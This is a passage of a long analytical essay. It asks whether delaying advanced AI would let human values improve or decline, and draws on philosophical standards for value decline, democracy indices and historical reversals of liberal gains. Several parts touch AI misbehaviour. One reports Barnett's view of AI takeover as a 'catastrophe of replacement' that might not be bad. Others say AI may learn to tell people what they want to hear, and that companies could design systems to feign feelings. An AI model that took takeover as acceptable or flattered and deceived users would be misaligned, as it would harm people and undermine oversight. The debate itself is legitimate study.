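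In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should assume we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like", and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He puts the probability of survival (S) above 80 per cent and quality given survival (Q) below 10 per cent of the best feasible level. If S were exactly 80 per cent and Q exactly 10 per cent, raising Q to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing the entire risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 12.5 and 1 × 10 both equal 10. A delay that improved values only slightly could then do as much good through values as through safety. These figures are uncertain, however. In 2022 MacAskill thought Q was below 1 per cent, and he has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

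A delay would only postpone the date at which someone might lock in values, so it helps only if people correct their errors in the meantime. The history of animal farming is discouraging, because factory farming spread while concern for animals grew. Enslaved people and women fought for themselves through rebellions and campaigns, which animals cannot do. Kitcher's method for moral progress begins with somebody's resentment, so people would have to feel it on the animals' behalf.

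Reformers have sometimes done this for others. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, devoted himself in the first half of the eighteenth century to turning his fellow Quakers against it. People mocked him, but Parliament abolished slavery about a century after he began. Wyman-McCarthy reports that MacAskill keeps a picture of Lay on his desk and thinks most of us already sense that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong but ignore it. Most eighteenth-century Britons felt a similar unease about slavery and for a long time did almost nothing about it.

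MacAskill's remedy is to keep values open to change, whenever advanced AI arrives. He calls the goal "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions reflectively. If advanced AI arrived early in such a society, people could still correct their mistakes afterwards, perhaps with its help. The errors in today's values are therefore a reason for delay only if an early arrival would probably lead to lock-in and waiting would give us better values or better protection against locking in bad ones.

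## When a change in values counts as a decline

People who expect values to worsen during a delay and people who expect them to improve both assume that we can tell better values from worse. Some writers doubt this, and suspect that much of the fear about future values comes from treating different values as worse ones. *Value drift* is any change in the values people hold, good or bad. *Value decline* is a change for the worse by a standard that one can state. Over thirty years, drift is almost certain. Anyone who claims that it would also be decline has to choose a standard and defend it, which people who warn of a less liberal future seldom do.

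### A visitor from 1700

A devout English clergyman from 1700 would see moral ruin in England today. Most people stay away from church, and blasphemy, for which Scotland hanged a student in 1697, is legal. Unmarried couples live together, men marry men, and a cleaner's vote counts as much as a landowner's. *Future value change*, by the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2022), points out that chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the West since the 1960s, and that birth outside marriage, a grave matter in England until the early twentieth century, has arguably lost all of it. The clergyman would also give us no credit for caring about sustainability, a value that people clearly articulated only in the last decades of the twentieth century.

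We may judge the values of 2060 by how closely they match our own. An observer who uses this method will count any move away from his opinions as a loss, even if the new answer is better. Suppose most people now agree with him on twenty moral questions, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting a different answer within thirty years. The chance that at least one answer changes is 88 per cent. He would count every such change as a loss, so his finding of decline would be evidence only that opinions had changed.

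However, the thought experiment proves less than it seems to. We reject the clergyman's verdict because, by our own standards, toleration is better than hanging students. If no standard could rank the two societies, he would not be mistaken, and we could learn nothing from his mistake. We can correct part of his verdict without any moral premise. He may believe that God sends plague and defeat to nations that tolerate heresy, and three centuries of evidence count against that. He might still hold other parts after learning everything we know. He could even be right that something has gone badly wrong since his time, though factory farming is a more likely example than civil marriage.

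In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher calls for a systematic study of how values could change and how they should. He thinks that people who study catastrophic risks often have an "impoverished axiological imagination" (axiology is the theory of what is good), because they expect enormous changes in technology and hardly any in values. Danaher argues that people can see beyond the moral outlook of their own time, since historians and anthropologists regularly describe outlooks they do not share. We can also imagine taking a present commitment to its limit, such as by caring for robots as we care for humans. This makes strange futures easier to understand, but it does not show that they would be good. Danaher adds that people who are certain today's values are correct should also study how those values might change, so that they can protect them.

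### Five standards

The simplest standard is our present values. By this standard, decline is very likely, and repeated opinion surveys can detect it. Each year of delay then risks a loss, which favours early AI if that AI would carry our present values. But people alive today disagree with one another, so a liberal who appeals to "our" values means the values of liberals. By the same standard, the clergyman should have locked in the values of 1700 if he could. Someone can consistently accept this, since people generally want what they value to last, but that gives nobody else a reason to agree. Even by present values, not every change is a loss, since a society that ended child poverty would satisfy our ideals better than ours does.

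We could instead ask what we would value after ideal reflection, with full information, plenty of time and a fair hearing for every argument. On this view, values decline when they move further from what we would value after such reflection. Nobody can carry out the ideal process, so the evidence is indirect, such as which opinions people give up when they learn more facts or live among those they used to condemn, and whether they later return to those opinions. A delay does good if people use the time to reflect and harm if it makes reflection harder. The main difficulty is that two people might still disagree after ideal reflection, so the same change could be a decline by one person's standard and an improvement by the other's.

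Some philosophers believe in moral facts that are true regardless of what anyone would think, even after reflection. If they are right, the whole world's values could get worse without anyone noticing, because we can detect moral facts only through moral judgement, which is what we want to check. Agreement among people who reason independently is some evidence that they are right, but it is weak if they grew up in the same culture. If humans are slowly finding the moral facts, delaying AI helps, but if advanced AI would find them much sooner, delay may only prolong our errors. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI could not engage in genuine moral reasoning. But he worries that, because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, it is hard to train, and AI may learn to tell people what they want to hear instead.

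Procedural tests judge a change in values by how people came to hold the new values, not by whether those values are right. A change passes if it came about through free discussion, without coercion or deception. This is comparatively easy to check, because one can count jailed journalists and banned books. The same evidence might help with forecasting. Hopster raises the possibility that a long-established value is likely to last only if it has survived diverse and critical questioning. By the procedural standard, a long delay is harmless as long as discussion stays free. But the fairness of a procedure does not determine whether the resulting values are cruel or decent. After 1945 the Allied occupiers censored German newspapers and dismissed Nazi teachers, and few people regret the result. Failing the test removes a reason to trust the new values, but it does not show that they are worse.

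One can also judge values by the welfare of everyone they affect. Health, poverty, violence and satisfaction with life are all measurable to some extent, and far fewer children die now than in the past. Deciding who counts is much harder. Chickens already outnumber people and digital minds might one day do so, and we have no agreed way to compare their welfare with ours. This standard also counts the harm done by waiting, since people whom AI-developed medicine might have saved will die during a delay.

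### Three future societies

The table shows whether values have declined, by each standard, in three possible societies in 2060. The first is much more religious than today's but peaceful, and it leaves dissenters alone. In the second, state propaganda has persuaded nearly everyone to support the government sincerely. In the third, people care more for AI systems than for one another.

| Standard | More religious but peaceful | Persuaded by state propaganda | Cares more for AI systems than for people |
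|---|---|---|---|
| Present liberal values | No, if rights and toleration survive | Yes | Yes |
| Ideal reflection | Only if the faith depends on errors | Probably, since the support depends on deception | Depends mostly on whether AI systems can feel |
| Moral facts | Depends on which religious and moral claims are true | Depends on what the propaganda teaches | Depends on the moral status of AI systems |
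| Fair procedure | No, if people can question the faith and leave it | Yes | Only if someone manipulated people into it |
| Welfare | No, if lives go as well as before | Probably, in the long run | Yes if AI systems feel nothing, otherwise uncertain |

Secular liberals have little ground for calling the religious society a decline, since liberal values do not require unbelief. Upbringing is the difficult part, because children in a closed community may never hear an alternative to its faith. That counts against the community on a procedural test, although secular parents also pass on their values without asking their children. If the majority later made it a crime to leave the faith, nearly every entry in the column would change.

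The propaganda case is harder to judge than it looks because the people in it may be content, and a survey might even find them happier than before. But a government that controls information also hides its failures, sometimes from itself. In China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported inflated harvests while millions starved. If there are moral facts, the propaganda might happen to teach them, but people would believe them only because the state said so, and would have believed the opposite just as readily.

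Nearly everyone today would find the third society horrifying. Whether we would be right depends largely on whether AI systems have feelings. If they feel nothing, these people are neglecting one another for the sake of machines. If they feel as much as we do and outnumber us a thousand to one, it might be fair to spend most resources on them, though that would not show that any one of them matters more than a person. It also matters how people came to care about the systems. Affectionate customers spend more, so a company could design its systems to express feelings they do not have, and the change in values would then result from deception.

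### How human the future should be

Some disagreements about decline would remain even if we knew all the facts about AI minds. In the same discussion, Moorhouse distinguishes two views of a great future. In the first, which he calls "humanity forever", a great future resembles our world or carries on our values in many particular ways. To someone with this view, a world run by AI successors might seem empty, even if they reflected deeply on morality and did nothing that offended us. In the opposing view, a great future must have radically different values from humanity today, and perhaps different kinds of beings. Both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes but may disagree profoundly about what should follow.

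Moorhouse describes several coherent ways to accept deep change in values. People can care about whatever is ultimately valuable and trust the future to converge on it, or care about what they would value on reflection and expect history to follow a similar path. Both positions need evidence that events follow good reasons. People can also keep their present values and be satisfied if they need only a small part of the world to go their way and the rest contains nothing repugnant. A monk might not mind what the world values as long as his monastery survives. People with different values might also trade, if what each group wants is easy for the others to provide. Moorhouse notes that the *Better Futures* essays find these positions less tenable than they first appear, though he doesn't think they are "totally doomed". The last two positions also require whoever holds power to leave room for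 minorities, which a conqueror might not do.

Robin Hanson, who doubted that values could be locked in, also doubts that people are right to fear AI values so much more than the values of future humans. His *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, made worse by our ignorance of what future AI will be like. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. On this reconstruction, AI would deserve more fear than future humans if it were more likely to kill everyone, or to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both, because he thinks AI will resemble us more than people expect and future humans will resemble us less. Carlsmith replies that if human values would drift until the future was worthless from our perspective, people who care about the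 future would have a reason to seek more control over it. This reply may be troubling, because it would also have justified the clergyman.

### Barnett's mirror image

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement", though people usually treat it as the end of everything valuable. An asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity would presumably carry on and could build their own civilisation. Eight billion people would die, which he considers terrible, but the universe might still fill with minds whose lives matter.

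Barnett has argued in online exchanges that the case for delay can also be turned against it. Supporters of delay reason that we should wait because we do not know what AI systems will value and the stakes are astronomical. But AI systems might have better values than humans by an impartial standard. Waiting would then make AI more likely to serve human interests and would entrench inferior human values, an equally astronomical loss. Barnett thinks we have about as little evidence for this possibility as for the opposite one, so he sets the far future aside and judges AI by its more predictable effects on people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in that decade.

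David Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's essay, replied that a future under AI and a future under humans are extremely unlikely to be equally valuable, so a takeover must matter greatly in the long run. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover may only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger would not accept this even if the chance of eventually losing control were 99.9999999 per cent. If a human future contained 10²³ lives and an AI future were worthless, the remaining one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control would be worth a hundred trillion lives. This is a good reply to the claim that the harm is confined to the present generation, but it doesn't answer the opposite argument, that the AI future could be far more valuable than the human one.

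Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, gives a reason to expect the difference to favour humans. He compares human moral progress to sand in an hourglass, which eventually reaches the bottom because human minds are varied and their culture keeps shifting. He suggests that AI minds may be more like pebbles that never get through. Some might have only brief episodes of experience, or feel agony that stops only when humans approve of them. But Richardson assumes that there is a correct moral theory for humans to reach (he favours a form of utilitarianism), and he calls one of his probabilities a random guess. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, asks whether the dinosaurs would have argued that their extinction was bad, even though it may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge. The dinosaurs would have had a stronger complaint than the clergyman, because they died, while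 he only disapproves of us.

The symmetry also depends on the standard used to judge values. It fails if the standard is present human values, because we know roughly what humans value and can only guess about AI. A violent takeover would fail any standard based on how power changes hands. The argument is most persuasive to someone who has no evidence about whether humans or AI would do better, and who either counts the welfare of all minds equally or believes in independent moral facts. Such a person might still prefer to wait, because society can hand power to AI later but nobody can reverse an extinction. Barnett warns that waiting could entrench human values, but the delay itself is unlikely to make them permanent, because no human values have ever become permanent without advanced AI. The greater danger is how people use obedient AI once they have it.

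A similar symmetry applies between generations of humans. Early AI might lock in today's moral mistakes, so fear of the values people will hold in 2060 is a reason to hurry only if there is evidence that values are getting worse.

### Losses that most standards condemn

Hopster suggests a way to proceed without settling which standard is correct. Since nobody can predict future values with any confidence, he would first identify the changes that would do serious harm, then ask whether each is realistic, meaning that it has a known mechanism or precedent. Climate scientists face a similar problem with the collapse of Atlantic currents, which may be unlikely this century but would be harmful enough to plan for.

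The loss of free inquiry is the clearest candidate for a decline. It violates present liberal values, and it fails a procedural test by definition, because people cannot reflect well if they may not hear the arguments. If there are moral facts, a society that punishes questions has little chance of correcting its errors about them. The loss also harms welfare, for example when nobody may report a famine. It has happened before in an educated industrial country, Germany in 1933. To deny that the loss is a decline, one would have to assume that the censors were already right about everything important, and no government has been.

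Persecution and mass deception do almost as badly by most of the standards. A turn towards religion, a return to stricter sexual morals or a new concern for artificial minds does not do badly unless it comes about through force or falsehood, or somebody suffers for it. A forecast that the world will be "less liberal" after a delay can cover both kinds of change, and a fall in press freedom is much better evidence of decline than a rise in church attendance. But if AI arrived early, it could also end free inquiry if liberals used it to entrench their own opinions rather than the freedom to disagree.

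## How far and how fast democracy is declining

According to the best-known indices, democracy has been declining around the world for at least a decade. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, it fell abruptly in 2025. The indices measure fairly directly the loss that most standards condemn, because freedom of expression has deteriorated in more countries than any other aspect of democracy. They are less useful for predicting what a delay would bring, because the rate of decline depends on how one averages countries, researchers dispute how much of the decline is real, and democratic backsliding (a loss of democratic quality, usually caused by an elected government) often reverses.

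### Three indices

The most detailed figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, the freedoms of speech and association that elections need, and the strength of the courts, legislatures and laws that restrain the government. The ratings come from country experts, most of them academics, and V-Dem says that five or more typically rate each indicator independently. The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). By 2025 it had fallen by about 10 per cent to 0.37, the same level as in 1995.

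Global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with 54 countries getting worse and 35 getting better, according to Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group. Its analysts and advisers score political rights and civil liberties in 194 countries and 13 territories, awarding 0 to 4 points on each question, according to *The report Freedom in the World 2026* (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, 2026). There are 25 questions, so the maximum score is 100. Media freedom, personal expression and due process have declined most over the two decades, according to *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* (Freedom House, 2026).

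The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, scores democracy in 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10. Its analysts answer 60 questions, some with the help of opinion surveys. Unlike the other two, it also grades political culture. Its world average fell from 5.55 in 2015, as high as it has ever been, to 5.17 in 2024.

All three indices show democracy declining, but they are not independent of one another, because each relies on the judgement of experts who read much of the same news.

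### Countries or people

V-Dem's average looks much worse when countries are weighted by population. The weighted average peaked earlier, at 0.39 in 2003, and has since fallen by 30 per cent to about 0.27, a level last seen in 1978. Weighting by economic output gives a still larger fall. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and they do not think that progress in the Seychelles makes up for decline in India.

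India has nearly 1.5 billion people, about 18 per cent of humanity, and its score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, to 0.26. That alone lowers the population-weighted average by about 0.055, nearly half of the total fall since 2003. It lowers the average that counts all 179 countries equally by less than 0.002. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so it affects the population-weighted average much less than India does. But its score fell so much in 2025 that it accounts for about half of that year's small drop even in the average by country.

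Categories exaggerate the effect of small changes in large countries. *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (HeraldNet, 2026), by Freedom House researchers, reports that just 21 per cent of people now live in countries the organisation rates "Free", down from 46 per cent in 2005. Most of that fall happened at once, when Freedom House moved India from "Free" to "Partly Free" in 2021 after India's score slipped by a few points. Similarly, the share of people in Western Europe and North America living in countries V-Dem classes as liberal democracies fell from 82 to 42 per cent in a single year, mostly because the United States dropped into the category below. The United States is so close to the line that it could still be in the higher category within V-Dem's margin of error.

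If lock-in depends on the people who control advanced AI, the countries where they live matter far more than the Seychelles or even India, so neither average quite fits the question about AI. China scores 0.04, which leaves almost no room for decline. The United States has much more room to decline and has begun to do so.

### The United States

V-Dem's score for the United States was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, about the level of 1965. In 2025 the country fell from 20th to 51st place. The likely range for that year's score is 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall from 2024 is much larger than the margin of error. It is the largest one-year fall in the American record, which begins in 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 show a larger fall. Every larger fall since 2000 came with a coup, including one by a sitting president, in Tunisia.

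Much of the US decline comes from Congress constraining the president less. The score for how well the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. Nord and colleagues point out that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, which the report attributes to lawsuits against newspapers, pressure on universities and threats to broadcasters, among other things. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

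The score for elections did not change, because V-Dem rates them only in election years and the 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 vote. In remarks published with the report, its editor, Staffan Lindberg, calls the November 2026 midterm elections a critical test and expects the American score to fall further if the ratings for elections decline too (V-Dem Institute, 2026).

Freedom House reports a slower decline in the United States than V-Dem does. It still rates the country "Free", with 81 points out of 100, the same as South Africa, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). That is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, but the score fell 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties. On V-Dem's scale, the country lost the equivalent of 18 points in one year.

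Some of this difference is arithmetic. If E is V-Dem's score for electoral democracy and L its score for the restraints on government, the Liberal Democracy Index is

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74 and L was 0.75, which gives an index score of 0.57. Because half of the index comes from multiplying the two parts, a country that weakens in both loses more on the index than on either part. E fell by 0.10 that year, and L fell by about 0.14, working backwards from the published scores. The index fell by 0.18, while a plain average of the two would have fallen by 0.12. Multiplying makes sense because elections matter less when nothing restrains the winner, but it makes the index more sensitive than Freedom House's simple sum of points.

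### Have the experts become gloomier?

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubted that the world was becoming less democratic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they set aside expert ratings and looked at things that anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, their share of the vote, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. If rulers everywhere were rigging politics in their favour, they should be losing less often. Little and Meng found little sign of this, or of a global decline on most of their other measures. They did not deny that some countries had become less democratic, but they suspected that experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps because of so many news stories about democracy in danger, and were giving lower marks for the same conduct.

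If V-Dem's experts all became harsher over time, the change would be hard to detect. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is always harsher than the others, but it does this by comparing experts with each other, which doesn't work if they all shift together. Even a small shift could explain the measured decline, since the average country's score has fallen by only about 0.003 a year.

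In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that countable facts also require judgement, because somebody must choose what to count and decide how it bears on democracy. Most of Little and Meng's measures concern elections, and a government that censors the press or packs the courts can still lose an election. The researchers tested V-Dem's own ratings for growing pessimism and found little sign of it.

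The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including Knutsen, examine the components of electoral democracy separately. They find that where countries still hold elections, the quality of those elections has stayed roughly flat worldwide over the past decade, even by the experts' ratings. The decline began in freedom of expression and association, and a more recent series of coups, mainly in the Sahel, has added to it. If so, Little and Meng were right about elections, and incumbents can keep losing at the usual rate even as the press becomes less free.

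The four investigators defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". Between 2024 and 2025, the Liberal Democracy Index changed by a statistically significant amount in only four of the 179 countries. Over ten years, 48 countries declined significantly and 15 improved, which leaves 116 with no clear change. General pessimism among experts should have lowered most countries' scores a little, and such small declines could be hidden among the 116. But that pessimism could not explain Hungary's drop of 0.45 since 2009 or the decline in the United States.

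Experts' ratings of the United States could also be biased because many academics strongly dislike the Trump administration. But the executive orders, the idle Congress and the dismissed inspectors are matters of record, though experts might disagree about how much they should lower the country's score. The midterms will provide a test of the kind that Little and Meng prefer. If the president's party loses seats and the winners take them without obstruction, that will be evidence, independent of expert opinion, that elections still work.

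### How often countries recover

Backsliding has often been temporary. Nord and colleagues call it a "U-turn" when a country that has been losing democracy starts to regain it within about five years of the decline ending. By their count, roughly 70 per cent of the declines in the present wave, which began in the 1990s, have become U-turns. Elections were often the turning point, and most reversals came at about the end of the first electoral term. Reversals were more likely where courts and legislatures still had some power, the opposition was united, and large peaceful protests continued.

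Ten U-turns are under way. Brazil's began in 2022 and Poland's in 2023, when voters removed the governments responsible for the decline. Mauritius briefly ceased to be a democracy by V-Dem's standard, then changed its government in 2024 and regained 0.29 on the index. Recovery can be slow and incomplete, though. Poland's decline lasted about eight years, and the country is still less democratic than it was in 2015. Zambia became a democracy again after electing an opposition leader in 2021, but fell below V-Dem's standard again in 2025.

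The same report lists 44 countries now in decline. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline started, and 15 of those have already become autocracies. This is much grimmer than the 70 per cent figure but does not contradict it, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it later. The count of current cases also leaves out countries that recovered early enough to drop off the list, as South Korea did after its president's attempt at martial law failed. But some U-turns are very small. Benin counts as one, although it remains an autocracy and has regained only 0.05.

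In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used a longer historical record to estimate the danger. He found that democracies have been much less likely to collapse if they are rich and have lasted a long time. Both are true of the United States, so he considered a breakdown there extremely unlikely. His estimates predate the fall of 2025, and they concern the end of democracy, so they don't rule out a severe but lesser decline in its quality. Hungary is a reason for some caution about relying on wealth. It was a liberal democracy in the European Union when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2018. But Hungarian democracy was only about twenty years old in 2010, and no country with a democratic record as long as America's has become an autocracy in modern times.

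The chance that a democracy breaks down during a long delay depends heavily on the annual risk. A 0.1 per cent risk each year becomes 3 per cent over thirty years, but a 2 per cent risk becomes 45 per cent. Treisman's evidence suggests an annual risk near 0.1 per cent. The events of 2025 are a reason to raise that estimate, though nobody can tell from a single case by how much.

### What the trends imply for a delay

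The table extends each trend in a straight line for one, five and thirty years beyond its latest score.

| Index | Average change per year | Latest score | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, average country, since 2012 | −0.003 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| V-Dem, weighted by population, since 2003 | −0.005 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| V-Dem, United States, since 2016 | −0.031 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.41 | Below zero |
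| Freedom House, United States, over two decades | −0.6 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 63 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, world, since 2015 | −0.04 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 4.96 | 3.90 |

The projections in the last column are not believable. Extending V-Dem's trend for the United States gives an impossible score, while extending Freedom House's leaves the country with most of its present freedoms. If the V-Dem score kept falling at its 2025 pace, it would reach zero in just over three years.

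The projection also depends on the starting date. All these trends start at or near a peak, which guarantees a decline. The average country was about as democratic in 2025 as in 1995, so extrapolating from 1995 gives no change over the next thirty years. Extrapolating from 1975, when the world had 36 democracies compared with 87 today, gives considerable progress. V-Dem's four investigators warn that people often extrapolate and over-interpret current trends, and decline to forecast from their own data.

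A straight-line trend is also misleading because countries tend to stay much the same for years and then change quickly after an election or a coup. The average decline during a one-year delay would be too small to measure, but in 2025 the United States declined by about six times its yearly average. The case against a short delay must therefore rest on the chance of another sudden fall rather than on the trend.

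The possibility of recovery makes a medium delay look better than the table suggests. American democracy is now at its lowest level in about sixty years, so if advanced AI arrived soon, it would arrive at a low point. Five more years would include at least one presidential election, and most countries that recover do so after an early election. But a recovery helps only if it comes before advanced AI. If the decline continued through that election, those five years could give a government time to entrench itself, as Orbán's did.

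Democracy in a country could decline and recover more than once over thirty years, and the indices are of little use for predicting how democratic the country would be when advanced AI arrived. A 10 per cent fall in an index also would not mean a 10 per cent fall in the quality of the long-run future, because a modest loss of press freedom might hardly affect what AI locks in, while one unchecked ruler could determine all of it.

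### Institutions and the values of citizens

V-Dem's experts mostly rate what governments and institutions do. A military coup in Niger lowers the country's score overnight, even though its people's values haven't changed. Backsliding can even prompt people to show support for democracy. About 7 million Americans attended rallies on a single day in October 2025 against what organisers called Trump's "authoritarian" agenda, and protests against Serbia's government continued throughout that year. Elsewhere, voters have rewarded governments that weaken democracy. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's party won the 2025 midterms while the country's score was falling. Those voters may care little about press freedom, or they may care about it but care more about inflation, and the index can't show which.

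The indices are an even weaker guide to cosmopolitan values. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the American foreign aid agency and ended more than 90 per cent of its contracts. Nord and colleagues mention this because it damaged civil society groups based in the United States. The Liberal Democracy Index excludes the effects on people abroad, since it measures how a state governs its own population.

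For lock-in, however, institutions may matter more than public opinion, because public opinion affects the controllers of AI only if something makes them follow it. The fall in Congress's score from 0.86 to 0.61 means that an American president who wanted to use AI against the public's wishes would now meet less resistance, even if public opinion had not changed.

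## How often liberal gains have been reversed

Recent trends are a poor guide to the next thirty years, so it may be more useful to count how often societies have lost liberal gains and how long they took to regain them. The answer depends on the period chosen, because democracy looks like a brief exception over five thousand years but like a rising trend with interruptions over the last two hundred.

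### Five thousand years or two hundred

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that nearly all states were dictatorships from their first appearance about five thousand years ago until the nineteenth century. A few small states, most famously in Greece, had strongly democratic elements, but tended to lose them as they grew or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and trends of that length often reverse. European witch-hunting, for example, took off in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

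Garfinkel estimates a roughly four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. He warns readers not to take the figure too seriously. He thinks democracy's rarity in the past is enough to make a major decline more likely than not, and he also expects automation to weaken democracy.

One commenter objected that Garfinkel had looked closely at only one of two relevant reference classes. The first is past societies, few of which were democracies, and this supports his forecast. The second is trends that had already lasted two centuries, some of which, like the spread of Christianity and Islam, went on to last much longer. Nobody has counted how many did, and until somebody does, the commenter would stay closer to even odds. Another commenter thought we know enough about the causes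 of democracy to give its past rarity little weight. Large modern societies have to process a lot of information, and if democracies do this better than dictatorships, competition between societies will favour them. A third pointed out that established democracies reshape parties, armies and people's expectations in ways that make a return to dictatorship harder. Garfinkel doubted that this could preserve democracy for centuries if the conditions that produced it disappeared.

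These objections are stronger for a thirty-year delay than for a thousand years, because the conditions have less time to disappear. Even without them, Garfinkel's forecast is compatible with a fairly low risk during a delay. A four-in-five chance spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.16 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over thirty years. A rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott takes account of how long a trend has already lasted. If we are living at a random moment in the life of a trend that is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is T / (T + t). A 200-year-old trend would then have a 17 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, which is close to Garfinkel's estimate, but an 87 per cent chance of lasting another thirty.

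### Waves and reverse waves

Both calculations concern the end of democracy's long rise, but interruptions to it have been more common. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington 1991) divides the rise into waves, each followed by a reverse wave in which more countries stopped being democracies than became democracies. The first wave began in the 1820s, when the United States gave the vote to a large proportion of its men, and had produced 29 democracies by 1926. The first reverse wave began when Mussolini came to power in 1922, and by 1942 only 12 democracies were left. After the Allied victory the number rose to 36 in 1962, then fell to 30 by 1975. The third wave had raised it to 59 by 1990, a figure *The Tide Underneath the 'Third Wave'* (Rowen 1995) takes from Huntington.

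The first reverse wave reduced the number of democracies by 59 per cent and the second by 17 per cent. The second figure understates how many democracies failed, because new ones partly replaced them. Democracy broke down in more than 20 developing countries, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Even so, the world had more democracies in 1962 than in 1926, and more in 1990 than in 1962. Someone who counts only democracies could reasonably conclude that reversals last a few decades at most.

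### Six reversals

Counts of democracies leave out slavery, the treatment of women and much else that liberal values cover. The table lists six well-known losses and how long people took to regain roughly what they had lost.

| Reversal | Depth | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| France restores slavery, 1802 | Re-enslaved most black people in Guadeloupe and Guiana | 46 years (abolition in 1848) |
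| End of Reconstruction in the United States, 1877 | Most black Southerners eventually lost the vote | 88 years (Voting Rights Act of 1965) |
| Germany, 1933 | End of elections and free speech, then genocide | 16 years in the West, 57 in the East |
| China's Cultural Revolution, 1966 | Mass persecution, closed universities, at least hundreds of thousands of deaths | About 10 to 12 years |
| Iran after 1979 | Compulsory veiling; minimum marriage age for girls cut from 18 to 9 | Incomplete after 47 years |
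| Hungary, 2010 | From liberal democracy to autocracy, by V-Dem's classification | Began after 16 years |

Some of these cases count as recoveries only in a loose sense. China was already a harsh dictatorship in 1965, so returning to that condition restored very little freedom. West Germany became a democracy after foreign armies had conquered the country, too late for the people the Nazis had murdered. Losses can also deepen long after they begin. Louisiana still had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896, nearly twenty years after Reconstruction ended, but only about 1,300 in 1904.

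Hungary is the most recent case. The constitutional order broke down within three years of Viktor Orbán taking office in 2010, according to Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026). IPS Noticias' *El largo camino de Hungría hacia la recuperación* (2026) reports that his party redrew electoral districts so favourably that it won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote. In April 2026, on a turnout of nearly 80 per cent, Péter Magyar's opposition party won a majority large enough to change the constitution.

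A country can lose cosmopolitan gains while remaining a democracy. In 1924 the United States Congress set immigration quotas that favoured northern and western Europeans and kept out nearly all Asians, and it did not abolish them until 1965. This 41-year reversal does not appear in any count of democracies, because the country kept holding elections.

### Changes of belief and seizures of power

The reversal in Iran comes closest to having begun with a change of belief. Millions supported the revolution, and religious ideas inspired many of them. But others mainly wanted to get rid of the Shah, and thousands of women marched against compulsory veiling within weeks of his fall. The American immigration quotas also had wide popular support.

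In Germany and China, believers helped rulers seize power. The Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932, their best result in a free election. After taking office, they jailed opponents and bullied parliament into giving Hitler the power to make laws. Mao used young people's fervour to destroy his rivals in the Communist Party.

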